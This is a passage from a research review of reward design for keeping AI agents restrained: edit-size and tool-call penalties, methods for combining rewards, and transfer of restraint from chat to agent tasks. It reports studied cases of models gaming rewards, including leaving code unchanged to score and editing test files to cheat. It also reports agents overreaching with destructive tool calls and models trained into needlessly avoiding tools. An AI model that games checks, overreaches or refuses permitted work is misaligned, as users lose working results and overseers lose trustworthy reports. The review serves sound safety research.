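In all three studies, the copy trained with a restraint signal passed about as often as the copy trained on tests alone, or more often. Larger edits were therefore not necessary for accuracy by the end of training. They may still have been the easier way to pass early on, when the model was poor at finding bugs, and a model that rewrites most programs gets little practice at patching them.

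### When the safest edit is none

*CROCODIL* shows what can go wrong when a reward for small edits is generous to inaction. Its researchers found that open models tend to make larger edits to code that another model wrote than to their own. They trained Olmo 3 7B, the most aggressive editor of the five models they tested, on 355 editing tasks in the programming language Rust. Its reward multiplies two parts. The similarity part is

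$$R_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.33\,\dfrac{D_m}{D_h}}$$

where $D_m$ measures the size of the model's edit and $D_h$ the size of the human developer's edit for the same task. Each combines the number of characters changed with the number of lines. An edit of the developer's size scores 0.75, and one twice as large scores 0.60.

The execution part gives partial credit. A model gets 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for tests that already passed before the edit, and up to 0.4 for tests that the edit should make pass. A model that returns the function unchanged gets the first two amounts if the code still builds, along with an almost perfect similarity score, for a total of about 0.6. A correct edit twice the size of the developer's gets the same total. A model that is unsure how to make a change can therefore score fairly well by leaving the code unchanged.

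After training, 19.9% of the model's outputs were unchanged code. Fewer than 40% of those still built, so leaving the code unchanged usually received a reward below 0.6, but evidently it was rewarded often enough for the model to keep doing it. The model also became worse at small necessary changes, such as updating a renamed type everywhere it appeared. *CROCODIL* describes this as under-editing.

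Overall, though, the model improved. On a scale where 0 is the smallest edit any model made to a task and 1 the largest, its average edit size fell from between 0.45 and 0.54 to between 0.15 and 0.24, depending on which model had written the code. It passed all the tests more often on code by the four other models (on Haiku 4.5's code, for example, its success rate rose from 12.4% to 20.9%) but less often on its own code, where the rate fell from 24.1% to 20.3%. When both the original and trained versions succeeded at a task, the trained one still made smaller edits, so refusing to edit doesn't explain the whole reduction. But the experiment didn't include a copy trained on the execution reward alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the similarity part.

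The researchers also tried a strict prompt that listed what to leave alone, which reduced edit size slightly on some models' code and increased it on others'. Prompts worked better in the Singapore study, where adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 across 50 model settings and raised pass rates by 2.3 points. On Qwen3-14B, a three-line limit reduced the excess from 0.123 to 0.024 with no loss of accuracy. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, asking GPT-4 for minimal changes raised its rate of smallest fixes on Verilog from 2.3% to 22.1% but cut its pass rate from 69.5% to 56.0%. Whether a prompt can replace a training penalty seems to depend on the model, as people who stress trained habits would expect.

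### Making agents pay for tool calls

Tool calls are easier to penalize than edits because a program can count them. Zeng and colleagues deducted reward for each call, which eliminated most of a model's calls with little loss of accuracy. The difficulty is that some problems need more calls than others.

*Acting Less is Reasoning More* (2025) introduced a method called OTC-PO. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes it as adding a tool-use penalty to training to remove redundant calls without losing correct answers. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), which proposes a different method, OTC-PO's target is the fewest calls in any correct run in a group of the model's own attempts. For example, if the correct runs in a group use three, five and nine calls, the target is three. If every correct run uses nine calls, the target is nine, even if one would have been enough. The target also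 shifts as the model changes.

*Beacon* (2026) trains models to answer questions about images and penalizes writing code when it appears unnecessary. If any attempt in the group reached the right answer without code, correct attempts that used code earn a reduced reward. Otherwise, they earn the full reward. This is a rough estimate of how much code raises the chance of success, the quantity that matters in the earlier formula for optional actions. A single lucky guess without code can distort the estimate, because it reduces the reward for every correct attempt that used code.

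*Act Wisely* (2026) compares tool use only among runs that got the right answer, so a model can't improve its score by giving up quickly. The paper reports over 90% less tool use and higher accuracy. If that result holds up, most of the removed calls were unnecessary, at least on the problems tested.

A penalty applied too early in training can discourage a skill before the model has learned it. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong early penalties on tool use may push models towards avoiding tools. This could be hard to reverse. With a cost $c$ per call, the earlier formula for optional actions becomes $p(1-p)(\Delta q - c)$, where $p$ is the chance of making a call. Early on, a model that uses a tool badly gains little from it, so $\Delta q$ is smaller than $c$ and $p$ falls. By the time the tool could help, the model may hardly ever call it. At $p = 0.2$ the factor $p(1-p)$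 is 0.16, but at $p = 0.01$ it is about 0.01, so any push back towards the tool is about 16 times weaker. One way around this is to wait until most attempts at a task succeed before applying a penalty, as *QiMeng-PRepair* did for edits.

*CARE-PO* lists other reported failures. An efficiency reward can give every run in a group the same score, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. Search agents have collapsed during training, and some models have cut useful calls along with useless ones. More calls aren't always a fault. On number puzzles in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's average from below one call per attempt to about one, and its accuracy also rose.

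Like a length penalty, a penalty per tool call is a poor measure of harm, since it is the same for deleting a file as for reading one.

### Where the penalties came from

None of these penalties came from people comparing two results. Researchers wrote formulas for edit size and call counts, and a program ranked the pairs for DPO in the Singapore study. The discriminator learned from human-written fixes, which are demonstrations. The experiments therefore support the claim that a model can learn to limit extra work while training on outcomes, but they don't settle whether human preferences or outcome rewards have more influence on how much an agent does.

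The closest thing to preference data is the judgment of the three developers who compared repairs. A reward model trained on their choices would probably favor small edits, since the excess measure often matched those choices. But the developers were asked which patch was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original, not which they would rather receive. GPT-5.5 labelled 64.2% of 530 working repairs with high excess as adding broad validation, checks or fallbacks. Some users would welcome those additions, particularly if they read only the agent's summary of the work.

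Nearly all of these experiments also had a model return a single piece of code or answer a question, so they are weak evidence about what an agent does to the rest of a project.

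## How a penalty on overreach can be outweighed when rewards are combined

In the code-repair experiments, models trained with an edit penalty passed the tests about as often as models trained without one. On a harder job, an agent may face a trade-off, because a run that changes more of the project can also be more likely to finish. Whether the penalty still restrains the agent then depends on how the developer combines it with the reward for finishing.

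As an invented example, suppose training can lead to either of two policies, or ways of behaving. The narrow policy passes 60% of tasks and never overreaches. The broad policy passes 75% and overreaches in 30% of runs. Let $T$ be 1 if a run passes and 0 if it fails, and let $O$ be 1 if the agent overreaches and 0 if it doesn't.

### Four ways to combine the rewards

The simplest method is a weighted sum, $R = T - \lambda O$, where $\lambda$ is the price of an overreach measured in passes. The narrow policy earns 0.60 on average and the broad one earns $0.75 - 0.30\lambda$. The broad policy therefore wins unless $\lambda$ is above 0.5. In general, the break-even weight is

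$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{q_B - q_N}{o_B - o_N}$$

where $q_B$ and $q_N$ are the pass rates of the broad and narrow policies and $o_B$ and $o_N$ are their overreach rates.

A product, $R = T(1 - O)$, gives zero to any run that fails or overreaches. If overreach is equally common in passing and failing runs, the broad policy earns $0.75 \times 0.70 = 0.525$ and loses. But an agent may overreach mostly when it is stuck, and then fail anyway. Suppose that in 100 runs of the broad policy, all 25 failures involve overreach but only 5 of the passes do. The policy then earns 0.70 and wins, because the product adds no penalty for overreach in failed runs. With these rates, the broad policy wins whenever fewer than half of its overreaching runs pass.

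A developer can set a hard limit on overreach instead of choosing $\lambda$, for example by asking for the highest pass rate with overreach in at most 5% of runs. The broad policy breaks that limit, but the agent could follow it on only one task in six, which gives 5% overreach and a pass rate of 62.5%. Training usually keeps the weighted sum but raises $\lambda$ while overreach is above the limit and lowers it while overreach is below. Here $\lambda$ would hover around 0.5, and the model could swing between the two policies as $\lambda$ crossed that value. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes methods of this kind as often hard to optimize and unstable.

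Developers can also apply a limit to each run. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Meituan trained its LongCat-Flash model partly on rubrics (lists of written criteria). A response that fails any essential criterion gets a rubric reward of zero. For writing tasks, though, Meituan sums the rubric reward with a reward model's score and a length reward, so gains from those two can make up for the zero.

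The last method normalizes each reward before adding them together, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation so that all the rewards vary on the same scale. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, normalizing across a batch of runs has the same effect as dividing each weight by that reward's standard deviation. For a signal that equals 1 in a share $p$ of runs and 0 in the rest, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is small when the event is rare.

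Suppose half the runs in the example's batch follow each policy, so 67.5% pass and 15% involve overreach. The standard deviations are 0.468 and 0.357, so normalization makes a stated weight of $\lambda$ act like $1.31\lambda$ and lowers the break-even weight from 0.5 to 0.38. If only one run in fifteen follows the broad policy, 2% of runs involve overreach and the break-even weight is 0.14. Normalization therefore strengthens the penalty as overreach becomes rarer, which should help eliminate what remains. But the developer can no longer read the stated weight as the number of passes worth giving up to avoid one overreach.

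### When hard tasks favor the broad policy

The broad policy's advantage in the example is 15 points. It would probably be smaller on easy tasks and larger on hard ones. In the table, only the pass rates change, and the broad policy always overreaches in 30% of both passing and failing runs.

| Narrow policy passes | Broad policy passes | Break-even weight in a sum | Narrow policy's product reward | Broad policy's product reward |
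|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 40% | 65% | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 60% | 1.33 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

A weight of 0.6 is far more than enough in the top row and far too little in the bottom one. If a model can tell easy tasks from hard ones, training with that weight will teach it to stay in scope on the easy ones and overreach on the rest. The average overreach rate might look acceptable even though the agent overreaches as much as ever on tasks where it is stuck. Developers who discard problems the model nearly always solves would also be training mostly on tasks from the lower rows.

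The product favors the narrow policy over a wider range of pass rates, but the broad policy still scores higher once the narrow policy's pass rate falls below 70% of the broad one's. A limit on the overreach rate would still hold, but enforcing it in the bottom row would require raising $\lambda$ to about 1.33 during training. At any $\lambda$ above 1, an agent that passes by overreaching scores less than one that does nothing.

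All of this assumes that the extra passes depend on the overreach. If the model can learn a policy that passes 75% of tasks and stays in scope, that policy beats the broad one under any penalty. The code-repair results suggest that models could learn a policy like this for small bugs. It is much less clear whether they could do so for a blocked deployment or a week-long migration.

### Adding against multiplying in practice

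Damani and colleagues compared two ways of combining the test result with the score from their discriminator, a model that estimates how likely it is that a person wrote a given fix. One version of the training multiplied the two, and the other added them. The choice made little difference for bug fixing. They suggest that the discriminator's score rises smoothly as the edited program gets closer to the original, so even adding steers the model towards small edits.

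It made a large difference on the number puzzles, where the model can cheat by altering the test file that checks its answer. An example with invented scores shows why. Suppose that early in training an honest attempt solves the puzzle one time in five and gets 0.5 from the discriminator, while a cheating attempt always passes the altered test and gets 0 from the discriminator.

| Reward | Honest, solving 20% | Cheating | Honest, solving 60% |
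|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Multiplied | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |

When the rewards are added, cheating is the better policy until the model becomes good at the puzzles, and a model that cheats from the start gets no practice at them. When they are multiplied, honest attempts earn more from the beginning. The model trained on the multiplied reward cheated somewhat around step 30, but the cheating soon fell to almost nothing, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognize it. Multiplying works here because the cheat is easy to detect. If the discriminator had scored altered test files at 0.5 too, cheating would have earned more either way.

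Multiplying rewards doesn't always work better than adding them. Liang and colleagues trained three small models to answer science questions correctly and in a required format, either adding the two rewards or multiplying them. Compared with adding, multiplying raised their overall score by 3 points for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B but lowered it by 1 point for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 9 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Most of the 9-point gap came from the harder of two question sets, where the model followed the format in 38% of answers after training with multiplied rewards and 77% after training with added rewards.

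This may be because the model answered only about 28% of those hard questions correctly. When rewards are multiplied, a wrong answer scores zero whatever its format, so a model that is usually wrong gets little feedback on format. The same would be true of overreach in an agent. Most runs fail on hard tasks, and a failed run that deleted a file scores the same zero as one that changed nothing. Training would therefore discourage overreach least on the tasks where the agent is most likely to overreach.

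### What goes wrong in a sum

Researchers who study training with several rewards have proposed different fixes for the weighted sum because they disagree about what is wrong with it.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes how GRPO loses information by adding the rewards before comparing each run with the others in its group. For example, each of two runs can earn one point for passing and one for staying in scope. If one run scores 0 and the other scores 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the other run scores 2, the advantages are the same, so a clean pass gets no more credit than a pass with overreach. The paper's method, also called GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group before adding them, which gives the clean pass +1.41.

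If two runs pass by overreaching and a third fails without overreaching, each scores 1 in total, and GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. GDPO with equal weights does the same, because each run's two normalized rewards are equal and opposite, although the paper claims that GDPO would tell runs like these apart. The developer has to give the rewards different weights to specify which kind of run is better.

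The same paper reports a more serious problem: a model tends to maximize whichever reward is easier, whatever the weights. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit, and the change became clear only at 0.25. They then gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct. The table shows results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

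| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct short answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for correct short answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Rewarding every short answer kept almost all answers within the length limit but reduced accuracy somewhat. Rewarding short answers only when they were correct restored the accuracy, but many more answers exceeded the limit. A reward for restraint is probably also easy to earn, since an agent that does nothing never overreaches. A penalty on overreach that is simply added to the outcome reward could therefore dominate early in training, even with a modest weight, while one that applies only when the task succeeds could be too weak.

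The worked example shows how weak the penalty on overreach can be. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a clean pass earns an extra $w$. The narrow policy earns $0.60(1+w)$ and the broad one earns $0.75(1+0.7w)$. The narrow policy earns more only if $w$ is above 2, so a clean pass must earn more than three times as much as a pass with overreach. The full product is stricter because a pass with overreach earns nothing.

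Bai and colleagues object to summing raw rewards because the reward that varies most has the most influence. If a preference score ranges over ten points and the test result over one, the preference score will determine most of the advantages. They also worry that a sum counts the shared part twice when two rewards move together, and that rewards partly cancel when they move in opposite directions, as passing and staying in scope do in the example. Their method, reward-decorrelated policy optimization (RDPO), puts the rewards on a common scale that limits outliers and then "whitens" them, transforming them so that they are no longer correlated. They report that it improved LongCat-Flash's instruction following and writing and left it broadly competitive on reasoning and coding.

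Olaleye and colleagues point out that whether correlation is a fault depends on what the developer wants the weights to apply to. A developer who wants one overreach to cancel half a pass needs no correction, because the plain sum of raw rewards expresses exactly that.

They also found a case where whitening backfires badly. With two rewards weighted $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is larger, whitening reverses the smaller one when their correlation exceeds

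$$\rho^{*} = \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

Above that point, training pushes the model to lower the reward it was supposed to raise. In one mathematics run, the format reward had a weight of 0.3 against 1.0 for accuracy, which puts the threshold at 0.55. The two rewards were almost identical by construction, and the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. (Equal weights, which RDPO uses, avoid this when there are only two rewards.)

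A conditional reward for restraint could run into the same problem. Suppose a pass has weight 1 and a clean pass has weight 0.5, so the threshold is a correlation of 0.8 between passing and passing cleanly. For the broad policy, the correlation is about 0.61, and whitening does no harm. If training then reduces overreach to 5% at the same pass rate, nearly every pass is clean, and the correlation rises to 0.91. The whitened reward would begin to favor passes with overreach just as the penalty was working. Olaleye and colleagues suggest an index of such reversals that developers can log during training.

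Liang and colleagues think the mistake is to combine the rewards at all before updating the model. However a developer scales them, they end up as one number, and conflicting goals compete within the same update. They call the resulting loss the "multi-reward alignment tax". Their method, PRISM, trains one version of the model's behavior for each reward and another for the failures, by giving a shared model different learned prefixes. It then blends the versions' predictions for each next token:

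$$z = \sum_{k}\alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}$$

Here $z_k^{+}$ is the prediction of the version trained on reward $k$, $z^{-}$ is the prediction of the version trained on failures, and $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma$ are weights that a developer can change after training. On the science questions, PRISM beat the best alternative by 17.8 points with the weakest model but only 0.6 with the strongest. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea, with a separate output layer for each goal.

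Such methods could let a developer make an agent more restrained with a production database and less restrained in a scratch directory. They don't remove the trade-off in the worked example, because someone still has to choose how much weight each reward gets. None of these papers measured overreach, and their second rewards were mostly for format, length or writing quality.

### When the penalty is too strong

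A penalty can also be so large that doing nothing becomes the best policy. Under the weighted sum, an agent that does nothing earns 0, and the broad policy earns less than that once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5. On a hard task, where the broad policy might pass 20% of the time and still overreach in 30% of runs, it earns less than 0 once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.67. If the model hasn't yet learned a narrow way to solve such tasks, it may learn to do nothing on them.

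Zhu, Lim and Kan's reward for small edits had this fault, since a working repair with an excess edit $E$ above 0.3 scored worse than a failed one. With $T$ for the test result as before, the reward is

$$r = -0.2 + T\,(0.3 - E)$$

The constant makes no difference in GRPO, which compares runs with each other. The rest of the reward is the test result multiplied by $0.3 - E$. When $0.3 - E$ is negative, a higher pass rate lowers the average reward. Damani and colleagues warn against this and require that the factor multiplying the test result never fall below zero.

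In *When Models Edit Too Much*, frontier models fixed bugs in the bounds of a list slice 87.4% of the time, with an average excess of 0.353. Repairs like those would earn about −0.246 on average, compared with −0.2 for returning the broken function untouched. A model that made such large edits would therefore earn more by leaving the code broken.

The small model in the experiment didn't learn to do that. Even when trained on tests alone, its average excess stayed well below 0.3, so a typical repair scored above a failure and the penalty mainly affected how working repairs ranked against each other. Applying the same reward to a model that rewrites most functions would be riskier. Giving every passing repair at least a small positive reward, or giving failures a lower one, would fix the problem.

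In a second experiment in the study, the researchers added a penalty on code complexity, since needless branches and nesting also burden reviewers. With the penalty, the average excess rose from 0.050 to 0.151, and added complexity rose from 0.185 to 0.769, which is more than the model added when trained on tests alone. The researchers suspect that the complexity measure is too coarse for one-line bugs.

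*PreciseCoder* (2026) criticizes edit-size penalties more generally, arguing that edit size is only weakly correlated with passing the tests, so a model trained to make smaller edits will give up some passes. That is a risk when the penalty has a large weight, though the penalized copies in the earlier experiments mostly kept their pass rates. *PreciseCoder* reports that its own reward brought edits down to about three lines per task without lowering the pass rate. The share of correct programs its models left alone rose from 31–37% to 47–52%, so they still changed about half of them.

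### Exact measures and learned judges

The example so far has assumed that $O$ is always right. In code repair it can be nearly always right, because a program computes the excess edit from a known reference fix. But the reference isn't always the smallest possible fix. The model that imitated the smallest fixes changed fewer tokens than the reference in 21.3% of its correct repairs of unfamiliar errors. An exact measure's mistakes stay the same throughout training, though, so a developer can find them once and allow for them.

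Outside code repair there is usually no such reference, so a developer would probably have to train a model to judge overreach. Such a judge can rely on the wrong feature. When Damani and colleagues trained their discriminator on whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the generated stories rose and fell repeatedly during training. Giving the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone made training more stable. A judge also can't penalize anything missing from its input, such as the deletion of a backup stored outside the source code.

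A learned judge can also become harder to check as the agent improves. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider tasks where success requires two things, such as passing the tests and staying in scope. A developer might check the judge of scope on the agent's latest runs by asking how often it scores a successful run above an unsuccessful one, with ties counting as half. If $q$ is the share of unsuccessful runs that stayed in scope, a perfect judge of scope gets

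$$1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

because it can't tell successes from runs that failed for another reason. For the broad policy, with overreach equally common in passing and failing runs, $q$ is 0.37 and a perfect judge gets 0.82. If training reduces overreach to 2% at the same pass rate, $q$ rises to 0.92 and the same perfect judge gets 0.54, barely better than guessing.

This happened on school mathematics problems, where an answer had to be correct and in the right format. As the model's success rate rose from 30% to 65%, the format judge's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, though the judge still separated successes from badly formatted answers almost perfectly.

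Retraining the judge on the agent's latest runs can do real damage, though it is the natural response to a falling score. Those runs contain hardly any overreach, so the judge learns little from them about how to recognize it. In Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments on heart recordings, this kind of retraining made the judge worse and led to more violations of the constraint it was meant to enforce. Keeping examples of the old failures in the training data prevented this. For overreach, a developer would need to save the runs in which an early version of the agent deleted the wrong file, and keep testing the judge on them long after the agent had stopped making that mistake.

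## Whether restraint learned in chat carries over to outcome-graded agent tasks

Every method of combining rewards described so far requires both signals to score the same run. In many training recipes, a program instead checks the tasks that have a right answer, and a reward model scores the conversations. Any restraint the model learns from people's preferences then has to carry over from chat to agent tasks and persist through any later training.

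### One model, two kinds of task

Researchers at Meta and New York University published a clear example of this split. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on two sets of prompts at once. For 100,000 mathematics problems, a program compared the model's answer with a reference answer. For 50,000 prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, a reward model scored the responses. Each batch contained both kinds of prompt, but no response got both scores:

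$$R = \begin{cases} T & \text{if the task has a checkable answer} \\ r & \text{if it is a conversation} \end{cases}$$

With this split, the formula for an optional action on a checkable task loses its preference term and goes back to $p(1-p)\,\Delta q$. The judges' opinion can affect that action only through the weights that both kinds of task train.

Suppose chat training that makes the model do less in conversation also makes it do less on agent tasks, but only a fraction $\kappa$ as much. If the two kinds of task are equally common and otherwise alike, $\kappa$ has the same effect as the weight $w$ did when one reward contained both signals, so a small $\kappa$ could discourage needless rewrites but not retries. Researchers have measured transfer mostly for skills and refusals, so there is no good estimate of $\kappa$ for extra work.

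Lanchantin and colleagues also trained models on only one kind of task, or on one kind and then the other. The table shows accuracy on 500 mathematics problems and the score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark.

| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 62.3 |
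| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 61.2 |
| Both at once | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Chat training alone lowered the model's mathematics score by 12 points. Mathematics training alone slightly improved its chat performance, perhaps because Arena-Hard includes some mathematics and code. The model kept what it had learned from chat when it later trained on mathematics, but later chat training erased what it had learned from mathematics and left its mathematics accuracy well below where it had started.

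This is mildly encouraging evidence that preference training can last through an outcome stage. But the researchers chose which saved version of each two-task model to report by its average score on both kinds of task, which favors versions that kept the earlier skill. The chat signal also didn't teach restraint. The reward model gave higher scores to longer responses, and the trained model's responses grew longer during training as it exploited this.

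Bhaskar and colleagues found a similar gap between the two kinds of task. Published models trained mainly on mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower, on average across chat and writing benchmarks, than models Bhaskar's team trained with a reward model. The published models also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Meta experiment.

When developers train a model in stages, a habit learned in one stage must survive the later ones to affect the final model. Tülu 3 (2024) trained on imitation, then preference pairs, then outcome rewards, and Olmo 3 (2025) kept that order. DeepSeek-R1 trained on both checkable and open-ended tasks. DeepSeek-V4 instead learned from separate specialist models. If the final model learns chat only from a chat specialist and coding only from a coding specialist, the chat specialist's restraint may have little effect on how it codes.

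### From chat to tools

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of reward hacking in its production reinforcement learning. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard preference training to a misaligned model, meaning one whose behavior conflicts with what people want from it. The model became aligned in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call evidence of this kind preliminary because it is unclear how large the gap between chat and agent behavior generally is.

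Restraint learned in chat may not fully carry over to agent tasks. Preference training mostly uses short prompts that state the important facts, and the model replies with text. An agent reads a long stream of files, messages and tool results, has to work out which facts matter, and replies with commands that take effect. For example, a user in a chat might ask whether it is safe to delete an old backup, and the model would sensibly advise checking first. During an agent task, the same backup might be one of forty names in a directory listing, with nothing to indicate that deleting it needs a check. A model could have learned to give the right advice when asked without learning to notice when it needs to check during a task.

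Training on agent runs in a harness would narrow the gap, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that this would close it. Other companies run the same model in harnesses its developer never saw, and the behavior may not carry over to them. This worry is reasonable because results on the overreach benchmarks differ greatly between harnesses.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares chatbots with tool-using agents on identical prompts. Prompts that the model refused in a text-only setting led to substantially more violations when it could use tools. The paper separates unsafe advice from unsafe tool calls, which a test of advice alone would miss, and distinguishes calls that the system blocked from calls that changed something.

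Those prompts were ones a model should refuse. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied something much closer to overreach. The study used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave room for harm. In one, the user says the disk is almost full and asks the agent to free as much space as possible, and the agent is supposed to infer that it should keep important files. One AI model simulates the tools, and another scores each run from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. The safety score penalizes risky tool calls made without the user's permission.

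All 19 open-weight models Plaut tested scored poorly on safety. They typically acted at the first opportunity, before gathering the information they needed, which he calls a "bias for action". The four models he chose for further training had all been through safety training by their developers, but that evidently hadn't taught them to check before acting. The developers' training may have failed to transfer, or it may never have covered similar situations, since a model can learn to refuse requests for weapons without ever seeing an example about deleting files.

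Developers could teach restraint directly on agent tasks, but it can spread to tasks that don't call for it. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B after it was trained to imitate safe behavior from AgentAlign, a dataset of agent tasks. The model's score fell from 64% to 17% on a test of tool use over several turns and from 86% to 65% on a second test, because it had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls. The AgentAlign paper had reported little loss of usefulness, but it measured usefulness on the harmless tasks in a safety benchmark, whereas the newer tests check whether the agent made the right sequence of calls. A developer who used only the easier test could mistake avoiding tools for being careful.

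### Does earlier training survive outcome rewards?

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) has the best-known evidence that restraint survives outcome training. It tested models on about 1,400 harmful prompts from five datasets, before and after further training. One automated judge scored the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 4, and another decided whether the response was harmful at all. Outcome training on mathematics or code barely changed the average score (−0.019), while training models to imitate worked solutions raised it by 0.828.

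The averages make outcome training look better than it is, though. Three of the six outcome-trained models had little safety training to lose, because they started from versions without instruction tuning, the stage that normally teaches a model to refuse. The table shows the share of harmful responses on the largest dataset, which has 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | Later training | Before | After |
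|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Outcome rewards, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Outcome rewards, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome rewards, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Outcome rewards, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Outcome rewards, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Outcome rewards, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
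| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (two models) | 9.9% | 27.5% and 50.3% |

The improvement comes entirely from the mathematics model, which answered most harmful prompts to begin with. The three models trained from instruction-tuned versions all got slightly worse, and the increase for the 32-billion-parameter model is too large to be chance. On the other four datasets, its rate barely changed. So outcome training did much less damage than imitation, but may have done some damage to the model that started out safest.

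That study trained models on mathematics problems, which give a model no reason to refuse, so nothing in training resembled the test. Search is a harder case because the model learns to act. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions with a search tool. The reward depended on whether the final answer matched the reference and whether the response had the right format. They then gave the models harmful requests, and an AI judge scored the refusals, the answers and each search query.

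In ordinary use, the outcome-trained models' refusal scores stayed within a point of the instruction-tuned originals, at around 92 out of 100 for Qwen and 97 for Llama. But when a simple trigger got the models to search early, the safety of their queries fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama, compared with the originals. The outcome-trained models made several harmful searches in a row, whereas the originals more often rephrased the request into something harmless.

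Even without the trigger, the outcome-trained Llama model sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases while scoring about 97 for refusal. This gap between its refusals and its queries may predate the outcome training, because safety scores without the trigger reportedly matched those of the original models.

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the reward, which favors searches that closely repeat the question because they are good at finding the answer. Instruction tuning had taught the models to rephrase harmful questions, but outcome training taught them to search for what the user had asked. Under the trigger, the average similarity between request and query rose from 0.62 to 0.86 for Qwen. GRPO did more damage than the older algorithm PPO, probably because it gives every part of a successful run the same credit.

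Reinforcement learning on agent tasks can also make a model slower to give up. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a report on a content-safety model, describes a question about which Vietnamese professor explained a case of two monks. Before the training, the model replied that its search results didn't identify anyone. Afterwards, it broke such questions into parts and searched for each. The developers chose this single example to illustrate an improvement, and the change probably does help with that question. On a task that only a person can unblock, the same habit would waste dozens of tool calls.

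Plaut's experiments are about agents throughout, although they don't use outcome rewards. He trained four models on ToolEmu with DPO, first on pairs in which the chosen run scored higher for safety and then on pairs in which it scored higher for helpfulness. He used half of the tasks for training and the other half for testing, and a different AI model did the scoring in each. He measured how much of the safety training survived as

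$$\text{Persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

where $S$ is the average safety score. For example, if the helpfulness-only model scored 1.0, the safety-only model 2.0 and the model with both stages 1.84, persistence would be 84%. That was the actual result, though these three scores are invented. Plaut had expected the helpfulness stage to wipe out most of the gain, as earlier studies of chat and search agents had suggested.

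Across all the training orders, including training on safety and helpfulness at once, a gain in one went with a proportional loss in the other ($R^2 = 0.77$). Some runs in the training data scored well on both, usually by gathering information and then offering the user clear options, but the trained models didn't learn to do this. Some of the restraint that remained may therefore have been a tendency to do less of the task.

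### Why a habit lasts or fades

One explanation for lost restraint is forgetting, where training on a new task overwrites what the weights held before. The drop in mathematics accuracy after chat training looks like this. Refusals, however, seem to be suppressed rather than forgotten. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that several reasoning models showed signs of refusing early in their reasoning, and that these signs fell sharply just before the final output. Yang and colleagues found something similar inside their search models, where outcome training moved the model along a direction that already existed in the instruction-tuned version rather than creating new internal patterns for harmful searches.

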